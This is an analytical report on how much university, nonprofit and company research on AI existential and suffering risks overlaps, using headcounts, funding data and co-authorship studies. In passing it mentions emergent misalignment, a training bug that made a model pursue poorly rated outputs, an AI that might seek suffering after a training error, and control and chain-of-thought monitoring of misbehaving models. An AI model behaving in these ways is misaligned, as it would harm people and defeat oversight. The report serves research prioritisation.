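# Overlap between academic and nonprofit research on AI and existential risk, and which research is most needed to reduce suffering risks

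## The question and the terms it depends on

Existential risks are risks that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its future in some other way. Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Universities, nonprofits, AI companies and government institutes employ people who study these risks, and much of their work involves advanced AI because it could cause both kinds of catastrophe.

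Anyone deciding how to use their money or career to reduce suffering risks (s-risks) has to ask what other researchers already cover. For example, a donor might be considering the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a British charity that works on s-risks from AI and set out to raise $400,000 for its 2026 budget. One of CLR's two main research agendas concerns malicious personas in language models. A persona is a stable character or set of traits that a model displays across situations. CLR collaborated on the original paper on emergent misalignment, the finding that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour often becomes malicious in general. OpenAI and Anthropic then did follow-up work on this finding.

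The donor can take this as a sign that CLR picks its topics well. It could equally mean that companies with far larger budgets will now continue the work, so another dollar to CLR would add little. Which reading is right depends on how closely the companies' interest in malicious personas matches CLR's. *S-risks*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on s-risks, so the stakes per person are high.

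### S-risks and existential risks

Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, defines an s-risk as a risk of suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far. The meat industry kills about 70 billion land animals a year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*. Yet Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, does not count animal farming as an s-risk that has come true, because the suffering would have to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude.

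An earlier definition, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), requires the suffering to be significant relative to all the future suffering that one expects and could influence. Someone who already expects a great deal of suffering would exclude an event that added comparatively little, even if that addition exceeded all the suffering in Earth's history. The fixed threshold is easier to apply. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, also uses it, and points out that a future with many fortunate lives still qualifies if it contains vast and severe suffering. In practice, people often use the term more narrowly to mean an outcome worse than human extinction. 80,000 Hours guesses that such outcomes are much less likely than extinction, but considers vast future suffering of some sort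 quite likely. Estimates of the probability of s-risks therefore mean little until one knows which definition they use.

The standard account of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). It covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. Bostrom describes four classes of existential risk. Humanity could go extinct, stagnate permanently before its technology matures, reach technological maturity in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it in good shape and ruin its prospects afterwards. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, under which humanity might survive but most future people would live badly.

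An existential catastrophe need not involve astronomical suffering. Suppose a pandemic kills every human, no other intelligent species takes our place, and the rest of the universe stays empty. Humanity has lost its whole future, but hardly anyone is left to suffer.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose, using the Center on Long-Term Risk's numbers, that humanity survives, settles the galaxy and fills it with 10<sup>35</sup> happy individuals, while its economy also creates 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy ones. Only one in ten billion individuals is unhappy, so on most views humanity has fulfilled its potential, but the unhappy still outnumber the people alive today by about a million billion to one.

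Baumann sets out all four combinations. The "suffering subroutines" in the table are parts of larger computer programs that can themselves suffer.

| | Astronomical suffering | No astronomical suffering |
|---|---|---|
| **Existential catastrophe** | Uncontrolled AI | Empty universe |
| **No existential catastrophe** | Suffering subroutines | Utopian future |

One can dispute the bottom-left cell. If humanity's "potential" means its potential for a future without severe suffering, then every s-risk is an existential risk by definition, as Baumann grants. This dispute is mostly about a word and does not change what research programmes do. A programme that works only on keeping humanity alive does nothing about suffering subroutines, and could even make them more likely, because a civilisation has to survive before it can build them.

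S-risks also differ in how they come about, and Baumann sorts them by cause:

- **Incidental s-risks** are side effects. An AI that wants to predict how people behave in a conflict might run huge numbers of detailed simulations, and the simulated people might be able to suffer. The AI has no wish to hurt them; it is indifferent, or unwilling to pay for a method that spares them.
- **Agential s-risks** involve someone who means to cause harm. A sadistic dictator with advanced technology is one case. Another is a war in which one side threatens to create suffering to make the other yield, and then carries out the threat.
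- **Natural s-risks** need no powerful agent at all. Wild animals go hungry, fall ill and get eaten, and the same could be true on a great many planets.

Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, since nobody has observed life beyond Earth and there is little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale. If humans carried wildlife to other planets, the resulting suffering would count as incidental.

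### Who gives suffering priority

Most people who work on s-risks hold some form of suffering-focused ethics, on which reducing suffering matters more than other goals. Some versions give suffering more weight but still allow a great deal of happiness to make up for a little of it. On stricter versions, no amount of good makes up for the worst kinds of suffering. A related view, the Asymmetry, concerns only the creation of new lives, and holds that adding a miserable life is bad while adding a happy one is at best neutral. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a charity, takes a fairly moderate position. In *About us*, it describes extreme suffering as something that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh, and commits itself to cooperating with people who hold other values.

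How much priority s-risks deserve also depends on what one expects of the future. Baumann describes a method proposed by David Althaus, a co-author of the 2016 essay. It multiplies the amount of happiness one would demand in return for a unit of suffering by the expected ratio of suffering to happiness in the future. The higher the product, the stronger the case for working on s-risks rather than on preventing extinction.

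Suppose someone expects one unit of suffering for every hundred units of happiness. If they would accept ten units of happiness as fair compensation for one of suffering, the product is 10 × 1/100 = 0.1, so the future looks well worth having and preventing extinction looks good. If they would demand a thousand units, the product is 10, and the future they expect is bad on balance. The break-even point is 1, which matches the condition in the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay that preventing extinction is good by one's own values only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds one's exchange rate. The essay mentions that some prominent effective altruists put that ratio at a million to one, and argues that nobody could know enough about the future to justify such a figure. The same doubt applies to any other figure, including pessimistic ones. The product also leaves out how much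 difference one more researcher could make to either risk.

People who reject suffering-focused ethics also have reasons to care about s-risks. Nearly every moral view counts involuntary suffering as bad, but views differ widely about what makes a future good, so someone unsure which view is right can expect s-risk reduction to look worthwhile on most of them. The same uncertainty could instead support prioritizing humanity's survival so that later generations can work out what matters. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide replies that human values also tend to have lost control in futures with s-risks, so this argument does not apply only to extinction.

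Knutsson reaches a similar conclusion without adding up happiness and suffering. The argument starts from the premise that exposing people to a risk of extreme harm, without their consent and purely for someone else's benefit, is especially hard to justify. Knutsson therefore argues that efforts to prevent extinction should generally use only measures that do not raise the risk of severe suffering on a large scale.

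The points above don't settle how to rank these risks, because classical utilitarians, who give happiness and suffering equal weight, can accept them all and still prioritize preventing extinction. Many more researchers would welcome a fall in s-risks than would choose their next project to reduce them.

### Types of research

Technical research deals with how AI systems are built, trained, tested and made to behave. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk has run experiments on whether training a model on zero-sum games makes it spiteful in other settings.

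Strategic research, also called macrostrategy, is the study of which outcomes are likely and which interventions would help or backfire. One question it covers is whether giving AI systems goals closer to human values would reduce s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide describes how this apparently helpful step could go wrong. An AI that has nearly learned to care about suffering might, through one error in training, end up seeking it, whereas an AI with no interest in suffering has no reason to produce it for its own sake. Something similar has happened on a small scale at OpenAI, where a bug made a language model maximise the outputs that people had rated poorly. As 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research* observes, questions like this are usually several steps removed from anything a government could act on.

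Policy research is about the laws, institutions and agreements that should govern AI. For example, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for work on what governments would need in order to halt dangerous AI development, and how they should prepare for an international agreement to do so.

The border between strategy and policy is gradual. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* describes a spectrum from strategy research, which looks for good high-level goals, through tactics research, which looks for plans to reach them, to the development of particular policies. Two careful people could classify the same paper differently. Research on whether AI systems can suffer fits none of the three types well, since it draws mainly on philosophy and the science of consciousness, but incidental s-risks involving digital minds depend on the answer.

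### Who hosts the research

Universities host labs and research centres whose staff also teach students. Nonprofits such as CLR are funded by donations and can focus on a single aim. AI companies have safety teams with direct access to the companies' own models. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test models and advise ministers.

The line between universities and nonprofits is hard to draw, mainly because they share funders. The Cooperative AI Foundation is a nonprofit that funds research on how AI systems can cooperate. It began with $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry. According to the foundation's *Announcements* page, its first major grant was $500,000 for a new lab at Carnegie Mellon University under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer,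 with another $3 million to come from the Center. Macroscopic Ventures has also funded CLR and a New York University programme on the minds of animals and AI systems, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry.

Funders often support both university and nonprofit research. All ten grants that the Cooperative AI Foundation listed in December 2024 went to researchers at universities, including Oxford, Harvard and Stanford, but the foundation has also supported work on spitefulness at the nonprofit Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list of grants from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), includes $775,000 for a lab at the University of California, Berkeley, and $4.1 million for the nonprofit Epoch AI. Coefficient Giving is also a CLR donor.

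Some researchers also have both academic and nonprofit affiliations. Knutsson's article in an academic journal, the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, lists Stockholm University and the Center for Reducing Suffering, a nonprofit. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) lists the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, under a university, the nonprofit LawZero and the research institute Mila.

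This causes two problems for the donor. A tally made from staff lists will count some people twice. A university lab that looks independent may also rely on the same few foundations as the nonprofits, so that both shrink if one funder withdraws.

### What "overlap" can mean

Two research communities can share topics, people or aims, and can share any one of these without the others. For example, a university economics group and a nonprofit team might both study how software agents bargain. The economists want more efficient online markets, and they judge a bargaining method by the average gain from trade. The nonprofit team fears that powerful AIs will threaten to cause suffering and sometimes carry out those threats, so it judges a method by its worst outcomes.

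Suppose a new method raises the average gain by 5 percent but does not change the one-in-ten-thousand chance that talks break down and one side carries out its threat. The economists would have a good paper, and the nonprofit team would have learned something about bargaining, but the danger that team worries about would be as large as before. The two groups study the same topic with different aims, and their aims would still differ if a doctoral student worked for both.

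Work with a different aim can still reduce s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide gives the example of reducing political polarisation, which might reduce s-risks and which many people already work on because they want better government. When the best ways to achieve the other aim are also the best ways to reduce s-risks, s-risks are less neglected than the number of dedicated researchers suggests. The guide also argues that people worried about s-risks should prioritise a technical problem only if others might fail to solve it without them.

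Advising the donor starts with counting the people who do each type of research, in full-time equivalents (FTE), so two people at half time count as one. The next step is to measure shared topics and shared people through publications and co-authorship, which are much weaker evidence about aims. The third is to discount adjacent work, meaning research that people do for other reasons but that may still help. If a year of the economists' work does a tenth as much against s-risks as a year of the nonprofit team's, the discount is 90 percent, and twenty economists count as two. These figures can then be used to score each research area by how much one more researcher would add.

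## Counting the people who do each kind of research

Analysts count the people in a research field by listing its organisations and estimating how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each one do the relevant work. They then sort the entries by research type and host and add them up.

Most of the error comes from estimating how much of an organisation's work is relevant. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge University, studies AI ethics and the humanities as well as the risks from advanced AI. If it has 25 full-time researchers and a quarter of them work on those risks, it adds about six people to the count.

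### The counts of 2022 and 2025

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) counted AI safety as a whole this way and estimated about 600 FTEs in technical work and 500 in non-technical work (policy, governance and advocacy). McAleese's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the estimated size of the field grew from 400 to 1,100 in three years.

McAleese found organisations through Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, and then visited their websites. The organisation sizes in the table are intuitive guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and lists of publications. For the big AI companies, McAleese read research agendas and papers and counted the teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

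Curves fitted to the years 2010 to 2025 show the number of technical organisations growing by 24 percent a year and their FTEs by 21 percent. A straight line fits the non-technical data well, and McAleese puts growth there at roughly 30 percent a year for both organisations and FTEs. That figure must be an average, because a straight line rises by the same amount each year, so the percentage growth rate falls as the total increases. The number of researchers using the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar rose much faster, from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025.

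The growth rates don't match the headline totals either. Growing from 300 to 600 in three years takes 26 percent a year, and growing from 100 to 500 takes 71 percent. One reason is that the 2025 curves are drawn as if every organisation had always been its present size, which inflates the early years and makes long-run growth look slower than it was. For example, they include 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from 2010 onwards. The curve shows about 50 people in the whole field in 2015, but a reader who was around then remembered at most 30, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

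The rise since 2022 was probably slower than it looks, because the newer list includes more organisations and sometimes counts more of each organisation's staff. The 2022 count put the Leverhulme Centre at 4, after a reader objected to a higher figure, and the 2025 count put it at 25. Someone who works there estimates that only about a quarter of the 2025 figure is relevant, so the real change may have been from 4 to 6.

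The stated totals also differ slightly from the published tables, though this matters little next to the other errors. The text gives 70 technical organisations with 629 FTEs, of which 67 organisations and 604 FTEs were still active in 2025. The table has 69 rows, which add up to 629 FTEs, but its bottom line reads 645 FTEs, apparently left over from a version that listed the nonprofit Apart Research twice. For non-technical work, the text gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, while the table has 45 organisations and 489 FTEs.

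### Sorting by host and by topic

McAleese labels organisations by topic but not by host. Re-sorting the rows, without the three technical groups that closed in 2024, gives this:

| Host | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 136 (23%) | 53 (11%) |
| Companies | 163 (27%) | 20 (4%) |
| Governments | 51 (8%) | 85 (17%) |
| Nonprofits and others | 254 (42%) | 331 (68%) |
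| **Total** | **604** | **489** |

Some of the sorting is a judgement call. The university figure includes 5 FTEs at ACS, a research group in Prague with university ties. Without them, it would be 131. Most university entries are single professors' labs with between 3 and 15 people. Among the nonprofits, 78 of the 254 technical FTEs belong to Apart Research, MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety. These organisations largely train newcomers or provide a workplace for other groups, so some of their people may also appear under another employer. Of the 85 non-technical government staff, 50 are at the European AI Office, whose main job is to apply the EU's AI law.

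More than four fifths of technical FTEs are in four categories: miscellaneous research (190), interpretability (122), evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour (100), and the safety of large language models (82). Multi-agent alignment, the category closest to the problem of conflict between AI systems, has 11 FTEs, with 8 in Vincent Conitzer's group at Carnegie Mellon and 3 at the startup Softmax.

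Strategic and policy research are harder to separate out. McAleese labels 161 of the 489 non-technical FTEs "research", 223 "governance" and 79 "advocacy", but these labels don't show who does research. The 161 include 15 at Open Philanthropy, which mainly makes grants, and leave out 40 at the Centre for Governance of AI, which publishes a lot of policy research. Correcting for both and adding 20 forecasters at Epoch AI gives about 206 people who study strategy or policy. Only around a tenth of them are at organisations known mostly for strategic research: Forethought has 8, Rethink Priorities and CLR have 5 each, and AI Impacts has 3. Not all 5 at CLR work on strategy, because it also runs experiments on language models. Neither table has a category for research on whether AI systems can suffer, or lists an organisation devoted to it.

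Giving each organisation a single label also hides small topics inside large organisations. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts the field by research agenda instead. It estimates that 10 to 100 FTEs work on chain-of-thought monitoring (reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour), including people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. McAleese's table lists 4 for the same topic, all at one small organisation. The review's range is wide because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, but 4 is clearly too low.

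The 11 FTEs for multi-agent alignment deserve the same caution, since neither table lists the Cooperative AI Foundation.

### What readers corrected

The most serious objection, from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, was that the 2025 figures count people who work at AI safety organisations rather than people who do AI safety work. Many university groups do relevant research without calling it AI safety. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of a language-model researcher who divides their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods, and whom the count would leave out entirely.

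The same researcher put the Berkeley centre at about 18 technical FTEs, but the table lists 10. If the figure for a well-known centre with a public staff page is that far off, the figures for obscure groups may be even less accurate. The researcher also noticed that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that openly describe their work as AI safety. The technical table has only one Chinese entry, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University.

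Overcounts mostly affect broad institutes. The Leverhulme staff member who thought the count of 25 was too high expected the Ada Lovelace Institute's count of 15 to be too high as well.

Safety staff at the AI companies are the hardest to count from outside. The companies declined to give Olson (2026) figures for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, so the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles on the columnist's behalf. It found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The 2025 tables list only 105 people at the first three companies and none at xAI. Glass.ai found 119 at Anthropic alone, compared with 40 in the technical table.

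Much of that gap probably comes from differing definitions. Olson explains that Glass.ai counted people who keep systems secure or protect users' mental health, and even temporary fellows and people who report bugs for a reward. Few of them work on anything close to s-risks. Yet OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, again without offering their own.

Another reader estimated the undercount from past revisions. The 2022 count had fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, while the 2025 count has more than 100 for that year. People seem to enter the data years after they enter the field, so the reader suggested the true current figure might be 50 to 100 percent higher, or about 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from the new assumption that organisations never change size. That assumption inflates the 2016 figure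 but not the 2025 one, so the reader's correction is probably too large, even if the true figure is higher than the count.

### How many people work on s-risks

In September 2022, an 80,000 Hours profile by Benjamin Hilton estimated that fewer than 50 people worked explicitly on s-risks. The profile doesn't list the people or organisations counted, so nobody can correct individual entries. It also describes some of the work as movement-building, so the number of researchers was smaller still.

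Of the two key organisations in the profile, the 2025 count includes CLR, with its 5 FTEs, but not the Center for Reducing Suffering.

In 2022, at most 50 of the 400 people in AI safety worked on s-risks, or one in eight. Dividing 50 by the 2025 total of 1,100 gives fewer than one in twenty, but that compares figures from different years. If the s-risk group doubled between 2022 and 2025, as the estimated number of people in technical AI safety did, it could have had up to 100 people by 2025. There is no direct evidence that it doubled, and "a few dozen" is about as precise as an estimate can be.

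### Funding in 2026

The last count of the whole field dates from September 2025. At 21 percent growth, the number of technical FTEs would have reached about 730 by September 2026. The 2022 model's forecast of 484 technical FTEs for 2025 was already too low, and funding has since grown much faster than 21 percent.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders, whose entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. These totals count some money twice because a few of the funders give to each other, and $250 million of the 2026 total is a guess about the OpenAI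 Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants.

Few funders break their giving down by type of research. These are the clearest figures:

| Type of work | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (Coefficient Giving) | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AIs, plus some non-AI work (Macroscopic) | $30 million | up to $100 million |
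| Multi-agent safety (joint call by five funders) | none listed | up to $10 million |
| Biosecurity, for comparison (Coefficient Giving) | $65 million | over $150 million by September |

Macroscopic, the early backer of the Cooperative AI Foundation, has the priorities closest to s-risks, but its 2026 figure also covers animal welfare and work on reason and democracy. There is no usable total for research on AI sentience. Manifund mentions a private fund for digital minds at the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, but gives no amount.

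A larger database might eventually fill these gaps. *Announcing Trace* describes one that lets users break down $2.8 billion of AI safety funding by cause, across more than 4,500 grants since 2003. For now, Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some fund totals are guesses.

Funding totals undercount university research, as the headcounts do. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, an earlier attempt to add up the field's funding, left academic grants and company spending out of its chart. The 13 funders in the bulletin don't include government science agencies. For example, the total omits AI Forge, a programme through which the American agencies DARPA and NSF offer US universities about $1.5 million per award for research on topics such as interpretability and control.

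More funding does not immediately produce more researchers. Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million over two years and Epoch AI $68 million over three, and Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to spend more on computing power and higher salaries. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), which traces 18 research directions since 2005, finds that funding and research attention rarely rise and fall at the same time, and that one tends to follow the other by years.

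The effect could still be large for a small topic. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, the $10 million call for multi-agent safety would pay for 25 people for two years, more than twice the 11 FTEs in the 2025 table. Some of the money will go to people who already work on the topic, and the funders had not announced any winners by November 2026. But anyone who chose multi-agent safety because the table lists only 11 FTEs would be relying on a number that may soon be badly out of date.

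### From headcounts to neglectedness

Given all these errors, only the large differences are reliable. Even with 100 people working on s-risks and no correction for the technical researchers whom the count missed, technical AI safety would be six times as large. By this count, multi-agent alignment and AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing damage even if they are trying to, are equally neglected, with 11 FTEs each. But 10 of the 11 in AI control are at Redwood Research, the group with the new $70 million.

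A headcount also doesn't settle how much to discount adjacent work. If a year of ordinary technical safety research does 1 percent as much against s-risks as a year of dedicated work, the 604 technical FTEs are equivalent to about 6 dedicated people. At 10 percent, they are equivalent to 60, more than everyone in the 80,000 Hours estimate. The choice between these discounts changes the answer by a factor of ten, compared with a factor of two for the largest undercount any reader proposed.

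## Measuring overlap from publications and co-authorship

Publications give some evidence of whether two groups are doing the same work, which headcounts don't show. Papers that cite the same works probably deal with similar topics, and co-authors connect the groups they belong to. Researchers have used both kinds of evidence to map the fields of existential risk and AI safety, but mostly without separating universities from nonprofits.

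### Shared references

Bibliographic coupling links two papers when they cite the same works. The simplest version counts their shared references, but this gives famous works too much influence. Many papers cite Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, for example, and two of them may have nothing else in common. Fractional counting corrects for this by counting each shared reference as 1 divided by the number of papers in the dataset that cite it.

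Suppose two papers share two references. No other paper cites the first, while ten papers in total cite the second. The strength of the link between the two papers is 1/2 + 1/10 = 0.6, and most of it comes from the first reference. If we only counted shared references, the strength would be 2, and both references would contribute equally.

Software then sorts the papers into clusters, so that papers in the same cluster have stronger links to one another than to papers outside it. Researchers don't have to choose the topics beforehand, which is useful when people disagree about a field's boundaries, but they still have to read the papers in each cluster to identify its topic.

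*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to existential risk and global catastrophic risk. The latter usually means the risk of losing a large fraction of humanity or of a comparable loss of well-being worldwide. In July 2024, the team searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and found 3,437 documents containing either term. Some used "existential risk" in an unrelated sense, such as the danger an illness poses to a patient. The team dropped irrelevant clusters and documents with few shared references, which left 1,105 to review.

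These papers fell into ten clusters. Four are about particular sources of danger: AI, climate change, pandemics and new biotechnology. The other six cover the field's foundations, governance, transhumanism, food supply and resilience in a catastrophe, ways to manage risks, and how people reason about them. The AI cluster had the most papers, closely followed by climate change. The whole literature grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Some of these documents mention the risks only in passing, but Jehn and colleagues saw the same growth in an older bibliography, which Shackelford and colleagues compiled in 2020 using a machine-learning model and researchers who tagged relevant papers by hand.

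The only clear dip came in 2020, when the pandemics cluster grew and every other cluster shrank or stayed the same size. Researchers probably switched to COVID-19. A topic can therefore lose researchers quickly, even though its list of past publications doesn't shrink.

The largest overlaps are between the foundations cluster and the clusters on climate change and AI. Many of the field's early scholars were especially interested in advanced AI, so the founding texts and the AI papers cite much of the same work. The climate change cluster is linked more evenly to all the others. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, although people have studied it for about as long as human-caused climate change. Perhaps nuclear researchers don't use the two search phrases. Economists who study bargaining between software agents would be missing for the same reason, even if their work could help reduce s-risks.

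None of the ten cluster titles concerns suffering, but the AI cluster contains a 2017 paper on s-risks by Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor, along with several papers on whether digital minds deserve moral consideration. Judging by references alone, s-risk research looks like a small part of research on AI risk. This does not show that AI risk researchers already have s-risks covered, because bibliographic coupling is decent evidence that papers share a topic but almost no evidence that they share an aim. The same cluster also contains papers arguing that the existential risk from AI is overstated and that biotechnology or nuclear weapons deserve more attention, since critics have to cite the people they disagree with.

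### Shared authors

Homophily is the share of collaborations that stay within a group. To measure it, analysts draw a network in which each point is a person, labeled by group, and a link joins each pair of co-authors. They then calculate the share of links that join two people from the same group.

The result means little without a chance baseline, because it depends on group sizes. If one of two groups accounts for a share *p* of the link ends in the network, random pairing would put *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of the links within groups, which is 50 percent when the groups are equal. If 50 s-risk researchers and 950 other AI safety researchers all had the same number of co-authors, random pairing would put 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5 percent, of the links within groups. A homophily of 90 percent would then show no separation, and 83 percent would mean the groups mix more than chance predicts.

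In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often researchers in AI safety and AI ethics co-author papers within their own field. AI ethics here means the study of harms such as discrimination by deployed systems. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and narrowed these to 6,442 by searching for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then checking the results with a language model. The co-author network covers the 4,564 people with at least two of these papers, and 83.1 percent of its links connect people in the same field.

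To test whether this homophily could be due to chance, they compared the real network with two null models, which are artificial networks without the pattern being tested. One keeps the real network's links but shuffles the labels "safety" and "ethics" among its members. The other keeps each person's number of links but changes who they are linked to. Homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either null model.

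Roytburg and Miller don't state what share of links would stay within one field by chance, but their other figures let us calculate it. They report that 73.5 percent of the links involving a safety researcher lead to another safety researcher, and that the figure for ethics is 68.2 percent. Together with the overall 83.1 percent, this means that of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 cross between the fields. Safety researchers therefore account for about 55 percent of the link ends, and random pairing would keep 0.55² + 0.45², or just over half, of the links within one field. Links between the fields are about a third as common as they would be under random pairing, so the separation is real, but less extreme than 83.1 percent suggests on its own.

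By the keyword count, 51 percent of the people in the network have used terms from both fields. But the published percentages fit a network with only two groups, so these people seem to have been either left out or labeled as belonging to just one field. If they were left out, the 83.1 percent figure excludes the people most likely to connect the fields.

The classification also splits research needed to reduce s-risks between the two fields. The language model's instructions put AI governance and the moral status of AI under ethics, while the safety keywords include arms races and "multipolar dynamics", meaning competition between several powerful actors. Research on whether AI systems can suffer would therefore count as ethics, and research on conflict between AI systems mostly as safety.

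### How much depends on a few people

According to the abstract of the same paper, 5 percent of papers are responsible for more than 85 percent of the connections between safety and ethics. The results behind this figure are about authors, not papers. The 5 percent of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors joining each safety researcher to each ethics researcher.

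This sounds fragile until one looks at the null models:

| Network | Chains through the top 1% of authors | Chains through the top 5% of authors |
|---|---|---|
| Real network | 58.0% | 88.1% |
| Shuffled labels | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Changed links | 38.3% | 77.0% |

Shuffling the labels removes any meaning from "safety" and "ethics", but the top 5 percent still carry 86.4 percent of the chains. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having far more co-authors than everyone else. Only 1.7 percentage points are related to the divide between the two fields.

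Roytburg and Miller also tested the effect of removing the best-connected authors. Homophily rose from 83.1 percent to 85.8 percent without the top 100 and to 90.7 percent without the top 400. The chance level stayed close to 50 percent throughout, so this is fair evidence that well-connected people account for a disproportionate share of the links between the fields.

They also argue that connections between the fields collapse much faster in the real network than in the null models, but their data don't support this. After 200 authors were removed, the share of chains through the top 5 percent fell from 88.1 to 50.8 percent in the real network, from 86.4 to 47.5 percent with shuffled labels, and from 77.0 to 18.3 percent with changed links.

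The distances between people are also less dramatic than the paper's word "schism" suggests. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are random. They connect only 15.0 percent of ethics–ethics pairs, so ethics researchers are about as far from one another as they are from safety researchers.

### Universities, companies and nonprofits

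Neither of these studies compares universities with nonprofits, so a donor can't use them to judge how far the work of a nonprofit like CLR overlaps with academic research. Jehn and colleagues name four organisations that employ or used to employ many of the most prolific authors. Two are nonprofits, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. The other two are the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute. Nonprofits clearly produce a good part of this literature, but we can't measure their share with OpenAlex because it mainly records university affiliations.

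Roytburg and Miller left out preprints (papers posted online without peer review). They had reasonable grounds, since preprints may not represent the field well, and many later appear at a conference, so the same work could be counted twice. But much nonprofit research appears only as preprints, reports or forum posts. A nonprofit researcher who never submits to conferences is therefore absent from the network, along with any academic co-authors on that work.

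Some studies sort papers by host institution, but they cover companies rather than nonprofits. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities. It found 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from the universities.

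There was "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the two groups. But Strauss and colleagues point out that people constantly move between universities and companies, taking their ideas and contacts with them. Co-authorship doesn't measure this exchange.

Using the study's method for nonprofits would require changing how it assigns affiliations. Each author gets only one, and the eleven institutions in the study take priority over all others, so someone who works at both Berkeley and a nonprofit is counted under Berkeley. This is harmless when comparing universities with companies, but it would hide the joint appointments that connect universities and nonprofits.

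An earlier study covered company research in more detail. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024:

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
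| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Models made to misbehave for study | 1 |
| Safety of several interacting AI systems | 0 |
| Control of untrusted AI systems | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues also considered how each topic might benefit companies through reputation, regulatory compliance and more useful products. They expected little growth in safety by design, models made to misbehave, and the safety of interacting systems. The forecast for models made to misbehave now looks doubtful, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both followed up on emergent misalignment, which researchers study by training models to behave badly. A donor who used the 2024 table to pick a topic that companies would leave alone could have been wrong within two years.

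The zero for interacting systems is the most relevant to s-risks. DeepMind had published papers on how AI agents interact, but none specifically about safety, so the zero doesn't mean that the companies knew nothing about the subject. The count also covers only published papers, and each paper has only one label, so a paper that dealt with interacting systems as a secondary topic would be counted under its main topic.

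More recent figures show how much such counts depend on the definition of safety. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched titles and abstracts at leading AI conferences for safety terms. They found about 600 papers in 2022 (9 percent of the total) and more than 2,000 in 2025 (12 percent). Roytburg and Miller used many of the same conferences but found only 2,874 purely safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Their data lacked two of the big 2025 conferences, but most of the gap must come from their stricter filter. The most common topics in the newer count were false information and discrimination, which have little to do with s-risks.

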